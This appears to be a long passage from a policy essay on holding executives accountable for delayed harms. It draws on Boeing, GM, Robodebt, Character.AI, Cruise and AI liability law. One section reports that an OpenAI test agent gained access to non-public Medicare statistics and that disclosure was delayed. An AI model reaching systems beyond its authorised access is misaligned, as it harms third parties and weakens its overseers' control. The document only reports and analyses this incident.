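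The launch isn't a clear example of short-termism either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has a section on competitive pressure, and even an owner who would never sell might have chosen new engines rather than go years without a rival to the new Airbus. The promise to Southwest is more troubling because it attached a financial penalty to simulator training before anyone knew whether pilots would need it.

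Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019. He received no severance pay but kept about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the SEC's allegation that he had misled investors after the crashes, without admitting or denying the allegation. No regulator or prosecutor is known to have penalised McNerney.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA over pilot training. They prosecuted him even though he too had left Boeing, for a job at Southwest. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

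Boeing paid far more than any individual. In January 2021 it settled for just over $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. Airlines got $1.77 billion of that and the families of the dead got $500 million. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle a shareholders' lawsuit over the board's oversight. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 agreement, but a judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025, after Boeing promised another $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending.

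### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took much longer to recognise the defect in its cars. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition off while the car was moving. That stopped the engine and disabled the airbags. DeGiorgio approved the switch in 2002 although it didn't meet GM's specification. People were dying by 2005, but GM didn't begin recalling the cars until February 2014.

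By then Wagoner, who had run GM in 2002, had been gone for almost five years. Three more chief executives had since left, and Mary Barra had held the job for less than a month. She and the board hired Anton Valukas, chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM, to find out what had gone wrong.

According to Insurance Journal (2014), Valukas described 11 years of mistakes. GM's lawyers failed to act on warnings that the company might have to pay punitive damages, and safety staff tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving round a company car park. He wrote that Barra and other top officials knew few details about the switches.

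The problem of many hands was unusually severe at GM. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees". He found it extremely hard to identify anyone who had made a decision. Managers told him about the "GM salute", in which people at a meeting crossed their arms and pointed at each other to show that somebody else was responsible.

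GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice-president, a senior lawyer and DeGiorgio. DeGiorgio had stayed at GM for 12 years after approving the switch, so the company could still dismiss him, but it could no longer dismiss the executives who had run GM at the time.

Poor records had also helped hide the fault. DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so GM's investigators could not work out why newer cars seemed safer. An engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt bought a replacement switch, compared it with the one from her car and found the difference.

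In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety complains that even Valukas didn't go back far enough. He said he had interviewed over 230 people and examined over 41 million documents. But according to the Center, he interviewed nobody about why GM chose a short plunger, the part that held the key in position, in 2001 instead of the longer one it adopted in 2006. Valukas did look at DeGiorgio's approval in 2002.

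His instructions may explain the gap. In testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), he told senators that GM had asked him why the recall took so long. An inquiry into that question will mostly examine people who failed to fix the fault, many of whom still worked for the company, and is more likely to miss people involved in the original choice.

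GM's case is weak evidence for the claim about short-term incentives. Barra said the investigation had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. Engineers did consider cost in 2005, when they closed one proposal to fix the switch because no solution made an acceptable business case. But they treated stalling as an inconvenience and didn't realise that it disabled the airbags. They seem to have honestly underestimated the danger, although GM could have discovered it much earlier.

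The GM ignition-switch case is better evidence that later shareholders can end up paying for earlier decisions. GM went bankrupt in 2009, and anyone who had held its shares since 2002 lost nearly everything. The US Treasury became the main owner of the reorganised company and sold its last shares in December 2013, two months before the recall. In 2015 GM agreed to pay the government $900 million, and a compensation fund paid about $595 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The new company's shareholders bore those costs, and no individual faced criminal charges.

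### Robodebt

Robodebt is relevant here because investigators spent years pursuing people who had left their posts, and published unusually detailed accounts of what they achieved. It was a government scheme run by officials, so quarterly earnings and share sales played no part.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a computer system to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from July to December and then lived on benefits until June. She would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. If she couldn't explain the difference, the department would demand repayment.

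The department had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only in this way. Justice Beach, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), says the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that they should develop it. By early March the proposal stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved it, and the budget counted on the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

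Unlike the fault in GM's ignition switch, the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme showed early. By early 2017, people were complaining publicly and tribunals had rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. The government kept using it until November 2019. Official recognition came late, and by then many of those responsible had changed jobs.

Kathryn Campbell headed the Department of Human Services from 2011 to 2017, according to HR Career's *figures named in robodebt report*. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel testimony, reported on robodebt in July 2023. By then Campbell had a A$900,000-a-year job at the Defence Department. SBS's *First to go* reports that Defence suspended her without pay three days after the report. She resigned that month.

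She had left the department six years earlier, but she still worked for the government, so it could suspend her. Once she resigned, it couldn't dismiss, demote or fine her. The same thing could happen at a large company whose executives move between divisions before they leave.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme referred people to the public service's disciplinary body only if they still worked in the public service and could face a penalty, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Ministers and department heads referred others, including former department heads, some of whom objected that no law allowed former heads to be investigated. The Royal Commission (2023) had already recommended clarifying the power to investigate them, and Parliament changed the law in August 2024, a year into the disciplinary review.

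The next month, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that it had found 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13. Campbell had failed to make sure that anyone sought legal advice about the scheme in 2017, and had allowed a culture in which staff could not properly raise problems. Leon had told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". The investigators did not uphold allegations that Campbell had misled Cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice.

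The penalties depended almost entirely on whether officials were still serving. The investigators recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for four serving officials, one of whom retired before the penalty took effect. They could not penalise the former officials, although some would probably have lost their jobs if they hadn't already left. Former officials who broke the code must, for five years, admit it if asked when applying for government work.

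The Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, named Campbell and Leon but kept the other names secret. One of his reasons was that some former officials had done nothing serious enough to justify dismissal, so it would be unfair for them to lose their new jobs because of publicity. When reputation is used to punish people who have left, it is hard to keep the penalty proportionate, because nobody can control how a future employer will react to a headline, whereas a board can choose between a reprimand and dismissal.

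The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first refused to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Hundreds of people complained, and an inspector found that the decision was flawed because the NACC's head had a conflict of interest (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). The resulting inquiry took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026, the NACC announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* that two of the six, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four.

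Withnell misled officials at Social Services in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. He told investigators that he had always known it would, and that he had written the changes that made the proposal look as if it would not. Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a reply.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) did not refer either of the two officials to prosecutors. Investigators had found out what the officials knew 9 and 11 years earlier, which is better than most inquiries manage, but they had relied on the officials' own admissions. The law keeps what witnesses tell the Commission out of criminal trials against them, and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough.

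Taxpayers funded the compensation for the scheme's victims. A class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The class action was against the government, so none of the five senior officials whose conduct was the basis for the new claim had to pay any of it. Some victims may not get their money until July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

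### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters that users choose or invent. Shazeer later said that large companies worried too much about their reputations to launch anything fun. The founders released the app in September 2022, and it became popular with teenagers.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of using Character.AI. That August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology and brought both of its founders back to Google. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and both founders 81 days after the deal.

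The founders were still running Character.AI when Setzer died, but they left for Google before anyone publicly accused the company of causing his death. There is no public evidence that their move was related to his death, and Google had an obvious reason to want them, since Shazeer had helped invent the design behind modern language models.

Once they had left, Character.AI could no longer dismiss them, but Garcia could still sue them. Their new employer also had to defend itself in the lawsuit, partly because of its earlier links to Character.AI. In the model by Acharya and colleagues, a manager can move to a new job where the old employer can't touch their earnings, but a court can order a person to pay wherever they now work.

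In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to continue. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, without disclosing the terms. No court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death or whether either founder had done anything wrong. It is also unclear who paid. If a founder's company or new employer pays the whole settlement, the founder loses very little money. The law on when companies may pay for founders therefore matters as much as the law on who can be sued.

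### Two failures that surfaced quickly

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, and its cameras recorded what happened.

Cruise's managers knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played the video for regulators but didn't point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the viewings. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying the company had withheld information. Vogt resigned 48 days after the collision, and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders in December.

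GM, which owned most of Cruise, had taken 12 years to recall its ignition switch, but outside lawyers finished their report on the Cruise collision in under four months. They found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before a crucial meeting with regulators. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines to state and federal authorities, including $500,000 for submitting a false report. Losing its permits did far more damage, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion on it.

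On 18 June 2026, during a test of an unreleased model, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics on a website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The breach physically harmed nobody, and OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August while reviewing old tests after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

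Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, 110 days after the breach. He explained that the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but now thought it should have given a partial warning sooner. His apology and explanation satisfy most of Bovens's definition of accountability. OpenAI also faced possible consequences, since the government was considering whether it had broken the law and whether to require companies to report such breaches.

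The hearing was less successful at questioning whoever made the decision. Kwon runs strategy, and his public account did not identify who had approved the test or its safeguards. Sam Altman declined to attend, and an Australian committee has little power over someone who stays in the United States. Executives can apparently be beyond a forum's reach even while they still work at the company.

OpenAI could still change what it was doing, though, because it had found the breach while the work was under way. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search for other incidents. At that rate, it would spend more than $180 million a year. Kwon also said that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". He did not give the earlier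 figure, and the company decides what counts as improving alignment.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The case surfaced quickly because the company kept records, reviewed them and eventually disclosed the breach. A company that did none of these things might have left the same breach for its next chief executive to find. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts showed delays within the Australian government too.

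### What separates the cases

Six cases are too few to calculate how much each of at least four possible explanations mattered, but some of the explanations fit the cases better than others.

A long delay before a failure surfaces helps decision-makers escape accountability, because more of them will have left. But whether they leave before the failure surfaces matters more than how many years pass. DeGiorgio was still at GM after 12 years, while the founders of Character.AI left less than two years after releasing their product. Chief executives also tend to leave sooner than engineers, so a long delay can shift blame to more junior staff.

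Good records made the biggest difference to what investigators could prove. GM's unchanged part number hid a fault for years, while Cruise's cameras showed clearly what the car had done. The Robodebt documents increased a settlement of A$112 million to a total of up to A$660.5 million. De Brouwer criticised officials who wrote only that they needed to discuss something, so that they could later deny knowing about it. AI companies keep detailed logs of what their models do, which should make technical faults easier to trace, but those logs won't include a conversation in which a chief executive gives the safety team a deadline.

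The power to question former staff helped a great deal, but it didn't guarantee a penalty. Valukas was a private lawyer and couldn't compel anyone to talk to him. The Royal Commission could, and it established much more about what senior people had known. Yet Australia's disciplinary body could only record that former officials had broken the rules, and its anti-corruption body had admissions that prosecutors couldn't use. Garcia had no inquiry to rely on, but she could sue the founders directly. An authority needs the power both to find out what a former executive did and to impose a consequence, but different bodies often hold these powers.

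Public anger is harder to assess because all six cases provoked it. It probably helped to start inquiries. The anti-corruption body reopened the Robodebt referrals only after hundreds of complaints, although the conflict of interest undermined its original decision. Anger also isn't always directed at the right people. After the Boeing crashes, it fell mainly on Muilenburg, who deserved much of it, and far less on the people who had promised Southwest a discount four years before he took over.

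In most of the cases, authorities punished people and companies for misleading somebody. Prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, GM of hiding a defect from regulators, and Cruise of filing a false report. Muilenburg was penalized for what he told investors, and both findings of corruption over Robodebt were for misleading other officials. A false statement is easier to prove than inadequate testing, because investigators can compare the statement with what the person knew. Nobody can calculate whether a company tested something for long enough, since, as Downer argues, calculation can't settle that kind of question.

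Executives who leave early have an advantage because they have usually gone by the time regulators start asking questions, so they never have to choose between admitting the fault and lying about it. The findings against Campbell are an exception. The public service's code required her to act with care as well as to tell the truth, so investigators could apply it to the questions she failed to ask in 2017.

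## What the law can do to a current or former executive

If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the hospital will normally sue the company that made the model. American employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, so the hospital doesn't need to identify the employee who made the mistake. The company also has far more money than anyone who works there.

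Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, but the people who run a company have much less protection. Executives are liable for their own wrongful acts, and resigning doesn't cancel that liability. However, other people often pay on their behalf, and some claims expire before the harm appears.

### Taking part in a wrongful act

A delivery driver who carelessly runs someone over is personally liable, even though the victim will probably sue the employer as well. Under the same rule, a chief executive is personally liable for committing, ordering or taking part in a wrongful act, but not simply for holding the title.

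Ruth, in the earlier example, cut a safety test from eight weeks to two and left the company two years before the hospital attacks. Injured patients would have to show that Ruth made the cut herself, that it was unreasonable, and that the full test would have prevented the attacks. They would also have to persuade a court that an AI company owes a duty of care to strangers whom criminals attack with its product. Her resignation would not affect the claim, which concerns what she did in 2027.

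Florida is using this route against Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names him in nine of its ten counts and seeks to hold him personally liable. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. The state wants up to $10,000 for each wilful breach of its consumer protection law, and "wilful" includes breaches the defendant should have known about.

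In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. At Florida's maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation, the same number would total $750 million.

OpenAI moved Florida's suit against the company and Altman to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The court had not ruled on that request by mid-November.

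Families have sued Altman over at least five deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, filed the first suit in August 2025 and also sued unnamed employees, managers and engineers, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Manželé z USA žalují OpenAI, ChatGPT podle nich podnítil syna k sebevraždě*. Other suits followed in 2026 over a drug overdose (CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*), the death of an epilepsy patient who stopped taking her medication (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*) and the suicide of a 15-year-old in Lebanon (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*).

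The fifth suit concerns Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer who died in July 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, a central allegation in the wider litigation is that Altman learned Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered OpenAI to launch GPT-4o a day earlier, which left one week for safety tests. If that is true, his decision was much like Ruth's, and he made it to beat a rival. The allegations remain unproven, and the families would still have to show that more testing would have prevented these deaths.

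Altman is still OpenAI's chief executive, so these cases can't show how well the law works against somebody who has left. The Character.AI lawsuit is more useful because both founders had moved to Google before Megan Garcia sued. They argued that a Florida court had no power over them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Garcia conceded that the state's usual rule for out-of-state defendants didn't apply. She relied instead on an exception that treats a company and its owners as one. To use it, a plaintiff must allege that the owners controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this caused the injury.

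The judge kept both founders in the case, which Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, attributes to their personal involvement in the product. But Shazeer renewed his objection to the court's jurisdiction over him, and Garcia (2025) said in written testimony to the Senate that her lawyers were still opposing it in September 2025. The parties settled four months later. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) reports that the founders had raised the same objection there. Altman has reserved the right to raise it in Florida, but he lives in California, so the families suing him in San Francisco avoid the issue. Victims can still sue an executive who has resigned, but they may have to do it in the executive's home state.

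Investors can also sue individuals over the registration statement for Anthropic's IPO. Everyone who signed it, and everyone who was a director at the time, can be personally liable if it contained a serious falsehood or omission. Their main defence is to show that they investigated with reasonable care. Leaving the company doesn't protect them, but investors must sue within three years of the offering, which means by November 2029. Any money would go to people who bought the shares, not to a hospital.

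### Failing to oversee the company

An executive might pay no attention while someone else cuts a test, without ever ordering the cut. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law requires directors to oversee the company. The state's Court of Chancery set out this duty in the 1996 Caremark case. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

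Two later cases made the duty more relevant to safety. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue Blue Bell's directors after three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream, because the board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Courts now expect boards to monitor the risks most central to the business. For a company that trains the most capable AI models, those risks would surely include a catastrophe.

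In 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers have a duty of oversight too, mainly within their own departments. A head of safety would have to pass on serious safety warnings, while a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. The officer in that case, David Fairhurst, ran human resources until McDonald's dismissed him in 2019, and he was still open to a claim more than three years later. Delaware's courts keep their power over senior officers for such claims after they leave, so Fairhurst couldn't argue, as Character.AI's founders did in Florida, that the court had no power over him.

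But a claim for poor oversight belongs to the company, as do any damages. Its board decides whether to sue, unless shareholders can show that the directors couldn't make that decision fairly, perhaps because they would have to sue themselves. The claim against Fairhurst ended because the court thought McDonald's board could make that decision itself. After Ruth leaves, Omar's board may be more willing to sue her than her own board would have been, but if it prefers to avoid the publicity, shareholders will find it harder to sue without its consent.

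Boeing's shareholders brought two oversight suits. The first followed the 737 MAX crashes, and the court let it go ahead because the board had done so little to monitor aircraft safety. Insurers paid the settlement, and Boeing then set up new safety reports to the board. After a door panel blew out of one of its aircraft in January 2024, shareholders sued again, accusing the directors and officers of ignoring dozens of warnings. The court dismissed that suit on 13 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

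The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports and presentations to the board. The judge saw these as evidence that the reporting system worked, and held that the directors had used their judgement about how to respond. To prove bad faith, the shareholders needed to show that the board had received a warning so clear that ignoring it implied "a conscious disregard of duty". Ruth's directors would probably be safe if they had read the safety team's request, discussed it and allowed two weeks anyway.

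They would have less room to do this if the law required eight weeks of testing. The judge also said that directors have no discretion to break clear legal rules. A specific testing requirement, even one with no penalty for individuals, could therefore make the duty of oversight much stronger.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. In November, shareholders accused Alphabet's board of ignoring "red flags" about AI, but their suit concerns copyright and biometric data, according to *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026).

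Being a public benefit corporation doesn't give outsiders a claim either. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose.

### Conviction without proof of knowledge

American food and drug law is much harsher. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled. A jury convicted him without proof that he knew about the shipments, although it couldn't agree whether the company was guilty. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 by five to four.

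In 1975 the Court applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the cleanup to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and he had failed to do so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation.

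Park's fine was only $250, but a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

This responsible corporate officer doctrine largely avoids the problem of many hands, because prosecutors only need to show who had the power to stop the violation and don't have to trace the decision through committees. But the doctrine applies only where a statute makes the company's conduct a crime without proof of intent, and no American statute appears to do that for releasing a poorly tested AI model. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent or at least knowledge.

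Leaving office matters more in a criminal prosecution than in an ordinary lawsuit. If Congress had made it a crime to release a model without an eight-week test, Ruth would have committed that crime in 2027, and prosecutors could charge her after she left. If Congress had instead made it a crime to keep a dangerous model in service, prosecutors could charge her successor, Omar, over the attacks in 2030. They could not charge Ruth, even though she cut the test, because she no longer had the authority to withdraw the model.

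### Who pays, and for how long

An executive can lose a lawsuit without losing any money. Companies commonly promise to indemnify their directors and officers, which means covering their legal costs and sometimes the damages too. Delaware allows this when outsiders sue, if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they weren't acting against the company's interests. Ruth could probably make that case for an early release meant to help the company raise money.

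The protection continues after an executive leaves. If the promise is in the company's charter or bylaws, a new board generally can't cancel it after the conduct in question. Omar's company might therefore have to pay the lawyers who defend Ruth.

Delaware law doesn't let a company cover an executive's damages or settlement in a suit brought on the company's behalf, because the company would be paying itself. Directors' and officers' insurance covers them instead. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, and most cases settle before then.

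Trout lists several ways insurers can stop the companies they cover from becoming careless, such as making them bear part of each loss or refusing to pay after gross negligence. But the part of a policy that protects executives personally often has no deductible, so a settlement may cost them nothing. These policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an executive who has left is exposed if the policy lapses before a claim is made. If the attacks bankrupted Ruth's old company, its promise to her would be worth little, and she would depend on insurance that somebody else had to keep renewing.

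Delaware also lets shareholders agree in a company's charter not to claim damages for careless decisions. This waiver has been available for directors since 1986 and for senior officers since 2022. It doesn't cover bad faith, so shareholders can still bring oversight claims, and it doesn't protect officers when the company is the claimant. It also doesn't bind hospitals or patients, who never agreed to it.

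Time limits are a greater problem when harm takes years to appear. Suppose Ruth cut the test in March 2027 and a patient died in the attacks in June 2030:

| Claim | Usual time limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' suit in Delaware | Three years from the decision | March 2030 |
| Most federal crimes | Five years from the offence | March 2032 |
| Wrongful death suit in California | Two years from the death | June 2032 |

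The shareholders' deadline passes three months before anyone knows about the fault. If Ruth hid what she did, Delaware judges can extend the deadline by not counting the time before shareholders had reason to suspect something. The patient's family has until 2032 because their time to sue starts with the death. If the attacks had come in 2033, the family could still sue, but federal prosecutors would usually be too late.

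Since late 2023, companies on the main American stock exchanges have had to recover bonuses that were too large because of an accounting error, even from former executives who weren't at fault. The requirement goes back three years, and companies can't indemnify the executives who have to repay. But it applies only when a company corrects its published accounts. If Ruth's bonus depended on revenue and the revenue was reported correctly, she would keep the bonus, however much damage the model later did.

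### Whom the AI laws penalise

The new AI laws apply mostly to companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or fails to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union can fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under its AI Act. None of the three laws sets a separate penalty for the executive whose decision led to the violation.

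At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. The European fine is large enough to change a company's plans, but Ruth would pay none of it.

A California law also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The lawsuit over the overdose cites this law, according to CNA. It should help plaintiffs against both companies and executives.

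In October 2026, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed going further with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking would also be liable.

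Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". Whether it could send a particular executive to prison would depend on how it defines a developer and what prosecutors could prove that person did. Hawley talks more about companies. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he told a hearing that AI agents are products and that "the people who made it" should be responsible when a reckless design causes serious harm.

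A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced development, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. A ban would at least spare courts from deciding how much testing was enough. Other proposals target only companies. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems, letting governments and individuals sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

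President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so none of these bills seems likely to become law soon. The delay could permanently protect some executives, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that weren't crimes at the time. Someone who approves a reckless release in 2026 and then retires can't go to prison for it under a law that Congress passes in 2028.

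### Should executives be personally liable?

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives should be personally accountable. He co-founded Nutrafol, which makes hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. He says he lost sleep because he was legally responsible for what his customers swallowed, and that this was good for the company. His staff had a safety checklist of what to test, but he says personal liability made him worry about risks that weren't on it. He also wanted to hear bad news early and was more willing to delay a product.

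Supplements come under the same federal Act under which Dotterweich and Park were convicted, so Tsetis worked under about the strictest rule American law has for executives. His account is useful evidence that such a rule can change how someone manages, but it is one successful founder's memory and doesn't include the companies that were careless under the same law.

Given the suits against Altman, Tsetis overstates his case when he writes that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable. But he is right that the personal penalties an executive faces for knowingly releasing a dangerous model are much less certain than the well-established ones for lying to investors about revenue.

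He would penalise leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but he doesn't want to punish every failure. Concealment is the easiest of these to prove, and underfunding is the hardest because a court would have to decide how much safety spending was enough.

In Common Dreams, the economist Dean Baker calls for criminal penalties for AI executives. He argues that existing laws cover many of the harms AI could cause, such as car crashes after an AI system hacks a city's traffic signals. He doesn't trust the current federal government to bring such cases and looks to state prosecutors instead. Baker compares AI executives to drunk drivers, who go to jail because they greatly raise the risk of an accident.

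The comparison with drunk driving supports punishing people before anything goes wrong. Police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, and a similar rule for AI would cover both Ruth and Grace, the rival who made the same cut and was lucky. But drunk-driving laws set a blood-alcohol limit, and AI has no equivalent measure of reckless testing. A legislature could create a cruder one by making it an offence to skip a test the company had promised to run.

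An editorial in DT Next argues for suing companies instead. It says that liability law already exists and that lawsuits have forced the makers of cars, aircraft, tobacco and opioids to change how they do business. It suggests that legislatures could go further and impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it didn't know about the danger. For example, the owner of a tiger has to pay when it bites a neighbour, however well the owner trained it.

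Strict liability would remove most of the difficulties in Ruth's case, because the hospitals wouldn't have to show what she knew or who chose the length of the test. It would also give the company a reason to supervise its executives more closely. But like a fine on the company, it would affect Ruth only if her board had tied her pay to what happened after she left.

Suing Ruth as well might not help as much as it seems. In the earlier $200 million example, the executive was $3.5 million better off cancelling the safety programme. Funding it would have lowered the chance of an accident in the seven years after she left by about 3.5 percentage points in total. The threat of a lawsuit would cancel out her gain only if she expected to lose $100 million after such an accident, which is everything she got for her shares. If she thought there was a one in ten chance that a court would take all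 of it, the threat would offset only about $350,000 of her gain, and less if an insurer would pay.

Insurance can't cover a prison sentence, and a rich executive may fear prison far more than a fine. This is the best argument for Baker's position, but it also means that prosecuting the wrong person would be a very serious mistake.

Prosecutors might well charge lower-level employees instead of executives. The only person they charged over the 737 MAX was a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Personal liability could also fall on whoever is most famous. Sam Altman may deserve to be a defendant, but a plaintiff would have reason to name him even if someone less well known had made the decision. The responsible corporate officer doctrine at least protects junior staff, since it applies to people with the authority to prevent a violation. But a court could use it to convict a chief executive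 whose subordinates had hidden the problem, unless she could show that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

Executives might also become too cautious. An executive who could go to prison for an accident, but would get only a small part of the benefit from a useful medical model, has a reason to delay it even when releasing it would save lives. According to the DT Next editorial, Altman has said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI can do. The people harmed may not be the ones who benefit, but he is right that delay also does harm.

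In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union personally liable for approving a sale too hastily. Insurance for directors was already becoming expensive, and the state feared that good candidates would refuse to serve, so the next year it let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness. Legal risk could likewise lead careful people to turn down the top job at an AI company, leaving the board to choose from the candidates who worried about that risk least.

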